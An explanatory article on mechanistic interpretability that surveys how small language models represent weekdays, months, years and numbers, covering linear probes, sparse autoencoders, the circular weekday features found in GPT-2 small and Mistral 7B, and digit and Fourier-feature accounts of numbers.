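# How small language models represent numbers, calendar words and letters, and what this means for reading their features

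## Tokens, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Between input and prediction, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, studies what those numbers stand for. Words with a natural order have proved useful for this. Numbers, years and letters follow a sequence from start to end, while weekdays and months repeat in a cycle. In several models, the lists for such words lie along lines, curves and circles that follow the order.

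Most of this evidence comes from small models, here meaning those with up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and weights that anyone can download. Within that range, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, while Google's Gemma 2 9B has more than seventy times as many. A result from one may not hold for the other, so it matters which model each finding comes from.

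### From text to vectors

A model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single digits or multi-digit numbers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, lists GPT-2's default settings as a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each token has its own vector, called an embedding. You can picture it as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space of 768 dimensions.

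GPT-2 small adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and passes the sum through its twelve layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, which works on each position separately. Each step adds its output, z, to the incoming vector, x, an update that Işık (2026) writes as y = x + z in the lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*. The residual stream is this running total, one vector for each token position, and an activation is its value on a particular input. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the final vector. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities for the next token.

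Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, used it to see how much context changes a token's activation. They compared the activation at the last token of each of 38,000 prompts with the activations of single tokens alone. Similarity was very high in every model and layer they examined, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the best match. So even deep in the network, the vector at " Tuesday" still largely represents that word.

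Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of such vectors is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three of these directions, called components, gives a two- or three-dimensional picture of 768-dimensional data.

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines the probe as a vector b, which recovers a property z if the dot product of b with the activation stays within a small error ε of z on every input in a chosen set. In practice, researchers fit b to labelled examples and test it on others.

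### Features as directions

Most of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its now usual form, in which a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, together they contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activation. The paper argues for this form partly because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode.

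Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of this hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and they count the circular representation of weekdays as one. The weak version is very hard to refute, and showing that one feature in one model is a direction doesn't guarantee the same for other features or models. They therefore want every claim tied to a model, a layer, a dataset and an exact definition of the feature.

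The accuracy of a linear probe can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent far more features than that. The proposed solution, called superposition, is to use directions that are *almost* perpendicular, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Each feature can then have its own direction, but with some interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues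 observed this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs to represent m features when at most k are active at once. The number grows like k log(m/k) if any decoding method is allowed, and roughly like k² log m if a linear probe has to read every feature. Both allow an enormous m, but far fewer features can be active together when they must be read linearly. A model could therefore store a feature along a direction from which no linear probe can read it reliably. Contrary to a common assumption, the proof also allows two features' directions to overlap quite heavily, provided that each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other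 feature's direction.

A single direction can represent only one number, and some properties need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for such properties. A feature whose values occupy a plane is reducible if some rotation and shift either makes its two coordinates statistically independent or splits it into parts that never occur together, one of which has lower dimension. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first case, and dog breeds that each have their own direction are an example of the second.

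Weekdays spaced around a circle fail both conditions. Fixing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible heights, so the coordinates depend on each other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points. Such a feature therefore needs a plane instead of a single direction. Engels and colleagues still regard it as linear in a looser sense, since the plane is flat and adds to the other features as a direction would. They accept that an activation is a sparse sum of features but reject the claim that every representation is one-dimensional.

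### Seven weekdays, three arrangements

The days of the week, numbered from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, can be placed one unit apart on a line, evenly around a circle of radius 1, or each one unit from the origin along its own direction, perpendicular to the other six. On the circle, the straight-line distance between days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7). With perpendicular directions, the distance between any two different days is √2.

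| Distance from Monday to | Line | Circle | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Thursday | 3 | 1.95 | 1.41 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.87 | 1.41 |

A linear readout recovers the day number exactly from the line, and with a cut-off it separates early days from late ones. One cut-off cannot isolate Wednesday, because Wednesday has other days on both sides. Sunday and Monday are not neighbours on the line, although they are consecutive days.

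The circle gives two readouts, the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which together identify the day. A single weighted sum of the two, with a cut-off, can isolate any one day or any run of neighbouring days, including Saturday to Monday. But the best linear readout of the day number explains only 66% of its variance. It puts Sunday at 5.0, below Friday at 5.8, because any weighted sum of a sine and a cosine falls again after it rises.

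If each day of the week has its own independent direction, a linear probe can recover any labelling of the days, including the day number, the coordinates on a circle, whether the day is on a weekend, and even the number of letters in its name. A probe can therefore recover the order of the days perfectly even when that order is only in the labels. Holding out a day tests for this. A probe fitted to six days gives the right value for the seventh if the days lie on a line or circle, but it has no basis for predicting that value if their directions are independent. PCA does not reveal an order among independent directions either, because seven equidistant points vary equally in six directions and no plane stands out.

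Real activations come close to this case. In 768 dimensions, a little noise is enough to make seven points linearly independent, and a probe can then fit any labels to them. To guard against this overfitting, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting their circular probes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs somebody to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry i,

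$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

and the decoder adds up the entries in those proportions,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b_d and b_e are constant vectors, and each d_i is a direction of length one. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how heavily. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each activation. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, together with the direction it adds and the inputs that activate it. Its encoder weights act as a probe and its decoder direction as a representation vector, so, by Garg and colleagues' argument, the two need not point the same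 way.

PCA can give at most 768 components for GPT-2 small. An SAE can have many more features than the model has dimensions, because only a few are active at a time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Joseph Bloom's SAEs as the standard ones for this model, with 24,576 features per layer, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Anyone can browse them on the website Neuronpedia. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, which favours tiling, where several features each cover part of a curve.

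A plain probe is usually better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at detecting a property specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, 2026) cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the activations themselves. They argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had specified.

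### Token-level features

Many SAE features, called token-level features, are active mainly on one token or a small set of tokens. Bricken and colleagues found them in a one-layer transformer, where one feature seemed to fire on every instance of the token " P", the first piece of words such as " Pattern". They attributed this to the small size of the dictionary. In larger dictionaries, the feature split into many, each for " P" in a different kind of context.

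The number of single-token features depends heavily on the definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the twenty tokens that most strongly activate each feature. A feature passed if the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest, one word and its variants made up at least 60% of the twenty tokens, and the token was a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 of the nearly 295,000 features across the twelve layers passed, 91% of them in layer 0. When the thresholds were looser and word fragments were allowed, 7,171 passed.

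Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features in Bloom's SAEs mostly reconstruct common single tokens. Their test lets several tokens share a feature, so one feature for all seven weekdays could count, although it would fail the strict test. They attribute the result to the SAEs' training data, where common tokens recur so often that memorising them lowers the training loss. When they gave an SAE a separate lookup table with one vector per token, the share of features that a token on its own could activate fell below 5%. This suggests that some token-level features reflect the SAE's training as much as the model.

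Other features don't depend on which token is present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that grows stronger the later a token appears in the text, and is active about 40% of the time. The term "token-level" can also mislead, because *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies it to any SAE that reconstructs one token's activation at a time, which includes every SAE described so far.

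### A shape and its use

Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, then runs the rest of the model. If the output moves towards the answer for that other input, the replaced part matters to the computation.

Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen direction to an activation and observing how the output changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) connects steering to the linear representation hypothesis, since a feature with a single direction can be adjusted directly by moving along it. When the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed vector moves every day forward by one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points 51 degrees away from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday.

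In a simpler intervention, Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features by subtracting them from the residual stream, then measured how the logit of each feature's own token changed. Across seven pairings of a model with a family of SAEs, the logit fell significantly more than under matched controls in 178 of 208 layers. The average drop was 0.52 for number and digit features and 0.06 for ordinary noun features.

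A plot cannot replace tests like these. PCA chooses directions by variance and an SAE learns from activations alone, so neither takes account of how later layers use the result. Bricken and colleagues concede that their features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that the network never uses, and they ran deletions to check. In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues found the weekdays arranged in a circle, yet on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" the model got 8 of 49 right, when random guessing among seven days would average 7. On months it got 10 of 144, where guessing would average 12. The model may still use the circle in ordinary text, but the circle's presence is no evidence that GPT-2 small can add days.

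## Weekdays and months: the circles found in GPT-2 small

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 small without using a list of weekdays. They took the 24,576 directions an SAE learned for one layer, sorted them into groups by the angles between them, and plotted what each group contributed to the model's activations.

Yedidia (2023) had already found a circular pattern in GPT-2. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* plots the 1,024 vectors that GPT-2 small adds to its tokens to mark their positions. Three components account for about 90% of the variance among these vectors, and in those three dimensions the vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted show the helix clearly (GPT-2 XL is the exception), but Yedidia does not explain the shape. These position vectors are fixed parameters, the same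 for every text, whereas Engels and colleagues looked for circles that represent concepts a model derives from the words in a text.

### From dictionary directions to a shape

The search relies on tiling, in which an SAE learns many directions spread around a plane and activates only a few at a time. Two directions could in principle cover the plane, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger set. Neighbouring directions in this set have high cosine similarity, so a method that groups similar directions should put the whole set in one cluster.

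For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used one of Joseph Bloom's SAEs. According to the download page for the set, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the training data was 300 million tokens of web text. The SAE they used takes the residual stream as input at the start of layer 7, after layers 0 to 6 have added their output. They divided its dictionary into 1,000 groups, with about 25 features per group on average. To do this, they used spectral clustering, a standard method that splits a network of pairwise similarities into a chosen number of tightly linked groups.

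Clustering by cosine similarity can group the seven weekdays even if they lie on a circle, where distant days point in nearly opposite directions. If seven directions are evenly spaced around a plane, each has a similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours but −0.90 with those three steps away, as Thursday is from Monday. The clustering can join distant days because it follows chains, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. The days may also share a component that raises every similarity, and this component can be large. A forum post on Google's Gemma 2 2B, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day-of-week manifold* (2026), compared the model's average activations for the seven days and found near-perfect similarity between all of them. (A CLT, or cross-layer transcoder, is related to the SAE.) Subtracting the overall mean made the similarities between distant days negative.

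The next step isolates what one cluster contributes. If S is the set of features in the cluster, the rebuilt vector for an activation x is

$$r_S(x) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

with the same strengths f_i and directions d_i as in the full SAE. All other features count as zero, and inputs that activate nothing in the cluster drop out. For the token " Tuesday", ideally only the part due to the weekday features remains, without the token's position or the subject of the sentence. Engels and colleagues then ran PCA on the rebuilt vectors and examined them in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.

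If only one feature in the cluster is active on a token, the rebuilt vector lies along that feature's direction. A cluster of seven single-day features, each active alone, can therefore produce only seven rays. The plot then shows how the SAE's directions lie relative to one another, but not the scatter of the original activations. Some of the plot's tidiness therefore comes from the SAE, but the order of the days still comes from the model, because the SAE learned its directions by rebuilding the model's activations.

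The features' individual labels don't help find such a shape. Neuronpedia automatically labels feature 4445 of this SAE "specific days of the week followed by a time indicator", which contains no information about the angle between this feature's direction and any other feature's.

Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. They drew points from two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 features on them. Nearly every feature in use lined up with one plane or the other, and clustering recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easier problem than GPT-2 because they set the algorithm to find two clusters, which was the right number. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so they had to choose one for GPT-2, and they used 1,000.

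### Testing for irreducibility

A round plot could still come from two simpler features that happen to share a plane, which is what the definition of an irreducible feature is meant to exclude. In symbols, a feature f is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

that either are statistically independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

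or form a mixture of two pieces that never overlap,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b).$$

The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so a fraction w of the inputs lies in a lower-dimensional space, and q describes the rest.

Real activations never satisfy such equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b),$$

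where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. For a flat cloud of points, they tried 1,000 rotations, counted the points in a 40 by 40 grid each time, and kept the lowest value. An S near zero means that from some angle the two coordinates have nothing to do with each other.

The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

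M is the largest share of the cloud's points that a thin strip can hold, however it is turned or slid. Half the strip's width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the strip's centre line, with ε set to 0.1. A high M means that much of the cloud lies close to one line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

An even, continuous ring scores well on both measures. S stays high at every angle, and the strip holds at most about 22% of the points, when it lies along the rim.

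A Gaussian cloud, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, has an even lower M, about 8%. But it fails on S, because its two coordinates are independent once its long axis lines up with one of them.

A one-hot code, in which each day has its own perpendicular direction, fails on M. In seven dimensions, the strip becomes a slab. A slab placed where the Tuesday coordinate is zero contains the other six days, or 86% of the points when the days are equally common.

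Seven separate points on a circle are a less clear-cut case than a continuous ring. A strict reading of the definition makes them a mixture, because the line through any two days contains two-sevenths of the points, but this only worsens their scores on the indices. The table compares the seven ideal points with two artificial or theoretical clouds and the weekday cluster from GPT-2 small.

| Cloud of points | M (ε = 0.1) | S (bits) |
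|---|---|---|
| Seven equally common points on a circle, calculated | 0.29 | 1.95 |
| Gaussian cloud, calculated | 0.08 | 0 |
| Toy mixture, measured by Engels and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Weekday cluster in GPT-2 small, components 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The weekday cluster is about halfway between the ideal circle and the toy mixture. A single strip holds nearly half its points, which is a large share for a feature that is supposed to require two dimensions. Engels and colleagues claim only that the cluster scores better than typical clusters on both indices, and neither index has a natural cut-off for calling a feature irreducible.

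### The circles

Engels and colleagues looked through roughly 500 of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 small and picked out the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The weekdays and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order in the plane of the second and third components. The years are clearest in the plane of the third and fourth components.

The first component is missing from these pictures because it mostly measures intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster responds to a token. Stronger activations are also further from the centre of the circle. In three dimensions, a token that activates the cluster with strength s and stands for the day at angle θ therefore lies roughly at

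$$s\,(h,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),$$

with h a constant. As s varies, the points for one day trace a straight line from the origin, and the lines for all seven days together make a cone. The familiar circle is the view down its axis. This may also explain part of the weekday cluster's high M. Seen from above, each day is a spoke instead of a point, and a strip laid along one spoke also catches the weak activations of every other day near the centre.

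They chose these clusters by eye, and only then ranked all 1,000 by the product S(1 − M), with both scores averaged over the planes. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Under another formula, which takes a cluster's better position in two separate rankings, the weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th, so only the months' position changed much. The eleven highest-scoring clusters also include one for the word "such" and one for "B", so a high score does not indicate that a cluster represents an ordered concept.

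Unlike weekdays and months, the years from 1900 to 1999 don't repeat in a cycle. If a model's representation of such a sequence can also be round, roundness alone is weak evidence that the model represents a cycle.

The order of the years also depends on which features go into the plot. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* applied PCA directly to the SAE directions for years, one layer later in the same model. With only single-year features, a few twenty-first-century years appeared in order, but no twentieth-century years did. When the analysis also included features that are active on ranges of years, the years appeared in order counter-clockwise. Features unrelated to calendar years were then in roughly chronological order by angle, with Saddam Hussein before Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and Donald Trump after them. The order was imperfect ("medieval" was close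 to "fascism"), and the labelled points were ones a person could guess a date for.

Engels and colleagues repeated the search on Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They trained SAEs for it with 65,536 features each, on more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was difficult at that size, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5, and treated each remaining connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters in layer 8. They inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found the weekdays and the months in circular order, but they report no circle of years.

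The Mistral circles also contain words other than weekdays and months. The word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. These positions would be unlikely if the circles were only an accident of how the seven weekdays or twelve months happened to be arranged.

A weekday loop also appears in a third model, though the days are less evenly spaced. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day-of-week manifold* gave Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "What day is k days after z?" and averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each answer. At layer 20 of 26, the seven averages lay in calendar order around a loop. Along a curve fitted through them, the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 5% to 25% of the loop, compared with 14% for even spacing. This result is not an exact replication of the GPT-2 one, because these activations represent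 the day the model is about to name, while the GPT-2 circle represents a day the model has just read.

### How surprising is the order?

Neither index uses the labels on the points, so a ring that ran Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on would score as well as one in calendar order. The calendar order is therefore separate evidence, and its strength depends on how often it would arise by chance.

Suppose that n labels fall at random around a circle. There are n! ways to assign them. Rotating the circle doesn't change the order, so each order appears n times in that count. Reading it clockwise or anticlockwise makes no difference either, because the direction of a PCA axis is arbitrary, and this halves the number again. The number of distinct orders is

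$$\frac{n!}{2n} = \frac{(n-1)!}{2},$$

which is 360 for the seven weekdays and 19,958,400 for the twelve months.

The odds of 1 in 360 apply to a single plot chosen in advance. Engels and colleagues had four planes to look at for each cluster, and they would presumably have noticed a circle of hours, letters or compass points too. If they could have noticed any of twenty seven-item concepts, in four planes each, there were 80 chances, and at least one would show a perfect order by chance about 20% of the time. By this rough estimate, the weekdays in GPT-2 small are not very strong evidence when taken alone.

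Luck is not a plausible explanation for the results as a whole. Even with the same 80 chances, the twelve months would come out in the correct order at random about four times in a million. The weekday order also recurs in Mistral 7B, with a different SAE and clustering method.

But the calculation rules out only a random arrangement. Neighbouring days might lie side by side because the model represents the week as a cycle, or simply because people write about neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, in similar ways. Either would produce the same order. The calculation also doesn't show that the shape is round, because the days would keep the same order if the circle were squashed into a long ellipse.

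Choosing clusters by eye favours circles whose order people already know, and no correction to the odds can fix this bias. A person recognises the weekday circle because the order of the days is familiar, but would probably scroll past an equally good circle whose order has no name. The search therefore shows that circles like the weekday one exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

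### Why so few?

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters across two models and found five clear cases, all related to the calendar. They say they don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, which a search through flat planes would miss. The clustering may also be too weak, or there may be few such features to find.

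There is some evidence that the groups found depend on how the features are clustered. In Mistral 7B, the weekday features form their own cluster only at a middle range of similarity cut-offs. With a low cut-off, almost all features merge into one cluster, and with a high one, the weekday features split into separate clusters. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* used a different clustering method and found a group of year features but no group for weekdays or months.

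The possibility that few exist has a theoretical argument behind it. Engels and colleagues extended the idea of superposition from directions to planes and larger subspaces, and asked how many could fit into d dimensions with only a small overlap δ between any two. For features of up to k dimensions, they proved that a model has room for at least

$$\frac{1}{k}\, e^{C d \delta^2 / k^2},$$

with C a constant. The number still grows exponentially with d, but going from one dimension to two divides the exponent by four. If this lower bound is close to the true capacity, planes are expensive, and a model has good reason to use single directions wherever they will do. Their upper bound is far higher, however, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the full k dimensions. The argument makes scarcity plausible without showing that it is real.

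Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is limited because it concerns only how the points are distributed, not whether later layers use them. They considered a causal definition, under which a subspace qualifies only if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always produces that other prompt's answer. They rejected it as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, which would have defeated the purpose of searching without labels. They tested separately whether models use the circles by intervening on them in Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which can do the calendar arithmetic that GPT-2 small cannot.

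## Numbers: size, last digit and repeating components

As numbers increase, their last digits repeat every ten steps, much as weekdays repeat every seven, though the numbers themselves never return to the start. There are three main accounts of how a language model stores a number. The model may place numbers along a line, with even or logarithmic spacing. It may store each base-10 digit separately. Or it may use Fourier features, which are pairs of directions that hold the cosine and sine of the number at a fixed period, such as 10. All three accounts have experimental support, partly because one representation can pass the tests for all of them.

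### Which numbers have a token

The tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, determines whether a number starts out as a single vector. For GPT-2, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 819 numbers with their own token, while *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives 520 as the largest such number. The two figures are compatible if 520 ends the unbroken run from 0 and only some larger numbers have their own tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) lists the ranges of single-token numbers for three larger models, including GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

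| Model | Numbers with a single token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 819 in total |
| GPT-J | 0 to 361, after a space |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 999 |
| Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 9 |

Mistral 7B splits 37 into the tokens "3" and "7", so it has no single embedding for the number. No vector can represent the whole number until an attention step brings information about the 3 to the position of the 7. Researchers therefore probe the last digit's position and skip the earliest layers. An SAE feature in such a model could represent 37 only after that step, at the position of the 7.

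Llama 3 has an embedding for 37, but nothing in the token itself shows that the number is written with a 3 and a 7. The model has to learn any connection with 36 or 47 during training.

### Numbers on a line

Even very small models place number words in order. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) studied ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT that comes in four sizes, each with two training lengths. They ran PCA on the input embeddings. Numerals from 0 to 20 and the matching words formed two separate clusters, but the values increased in the same direction in both, except that zero and twenty were out of place. The numerals from 1 to 100 formed a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together and round numbers nearer the middle.

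The spacing looks more logarithmic than linear. In all eight models, the words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" lay in order along the first component. Random placement would put five words in ascending or descending order once in 60 tries on average. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" was always the smallest, as expected on a logarithmic scale, because a thousand is ten times a hundred while each later word is a thousand times the one before. On a linear scale, "hundred" and "billion" would be almost in the same place compared with their distance from "trillion". The ordinals "first" to "seventh" were also always in order, but "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" often were not. Wennberg and Henter did not intervene on the models, so these plots don't show whether ALBERT uses the order.

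Some tasks require only the order of numbers. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien analysed how GPT-2 small performs one such task, "greater-than", including the outputs of its MLP steps. A model can compare two numbers equally well whether it represents them on an evenly spaced line, on a logarithmic line or as separate digits, so success at the task does not favour any of the three accounts.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for size in Mistral 7B and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Their prompts asked for the sum of two numbers, and a linear probe predicted the logarithm of a number x from the activation h at its last digit:

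$$\log_2 x \approx w \cdot h + b.$$

The predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer had no clear advantage.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The numbers had between two and ten digits, with 1,000 examples of each length. If the examples were spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone would explain 99% of the variance in log₂ x. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were nearly the same for numbers of the same length. By layer 10, they followed the actual values much more closely. But in every layer of every model, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the right number.

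Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral 7B on four-digit sums by adding the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19. The answer increased in 73% of cases. They counted any increase as a success, so the test shows that the direction influences the answer's size, but not that it can set a particular value.

One of their own experiments supports a digit-by-digit representation more than a linear one. On the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced Mistral's activation at the 6 with the corresponding activation from a prompt containing 9999. A probe at that position can read the number so far, which is 56 in the original prompt and 99 in the other. But the model answered 7212, the sum of 5978 and 1234, so the patch had changed only the hundreds digit.

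A line also has to be extremely precise to be useful for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. The unexplained 0.3% of the variance still means a typical error of about 1.6 over that range, and rounding to the right whole number needs an error below 0.5. When they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

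### Separate digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, noise should instead make its answers slightly too high or too low.

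They then trained a circular probe for each digit. It uses two weighted sums of the activation to place a digit d at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right),$$

so that 9 and 0 are neighbours. They fitted the probes to 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from 3 upwards. In other bases the accuracy was usually below 20%, although base 5 did better than that. The Llama result is the more informative one, because Mistral reads digits separately anyway.

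Reading the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions gave the correct value less than 1% of the time. This doesn't rule out a representation of size, because positions on the circle are only 0.18 degrees apart and even a good approximate code would fail the test.

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "x + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. This should shift the digit by five, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. A comparable intervention along a single direction for size succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore only partly determine the output. Levy and Geva say the model may have other, redundant representations, or some information may have already moved to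 later tokens before layer 3.

### The number 37 as a set of waves

A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into waves of different periods. It can measure how strongly the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on repeat at each period, such as every two, five or ten numbers. Zhou and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found pronounced peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

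A Fourier feature with period T places a number on a circle. The number's angle, or phase, is its remainder after division by T, multiplied by 360/T degrees. The table gives the phases of 37 at four periods.

| Period | Remainder of 37 | Phase | Numbers from 0 to 99 with this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | the 50 odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | the 20 numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | the 10 numbers ending in 7 |
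| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | 37 only |

In principle, the period of 100 is enough to identify 37 among the numbers from 0 to 99. But 36 and 38 are only 3.6 degrees away, or 0.06 on a circle of radius 1, so a little noise would confuse them with 37. With a period of 2, the numbers 37 and 38 are on opposite sides of the circle, a distance of 2 apart. The long period can therefore narrow the number down to a range such as 33 to 41, and the last digit then leaves only 37. None of the four periods distinguishes 37 from 137, because 100 is a multiple of each of them.

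Zhou and colleagues tested this division of roles in a GPT-2 XL that they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it was right 99.7% of the time. Filtering the long-period waves out of the outputs of its attention and MLP steps reduced accuracy to 5.9%, and filtering out the short-period waves reduced it to 27.1%. Removing the long periods from the MLP outputs led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the short periods from the attention outputs led to errors smaller than 6.

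Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random starting weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they kept embeddings from ordinary language training fixed and randomised everything else, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings had evidently acquired useful number structure from text.

### Why several probes can succeed at once

Levy and Geva's last-digit circle is exactly a Fourier feature with period 10, and their tens-digit circle is hard to distinguish from one with period 100.

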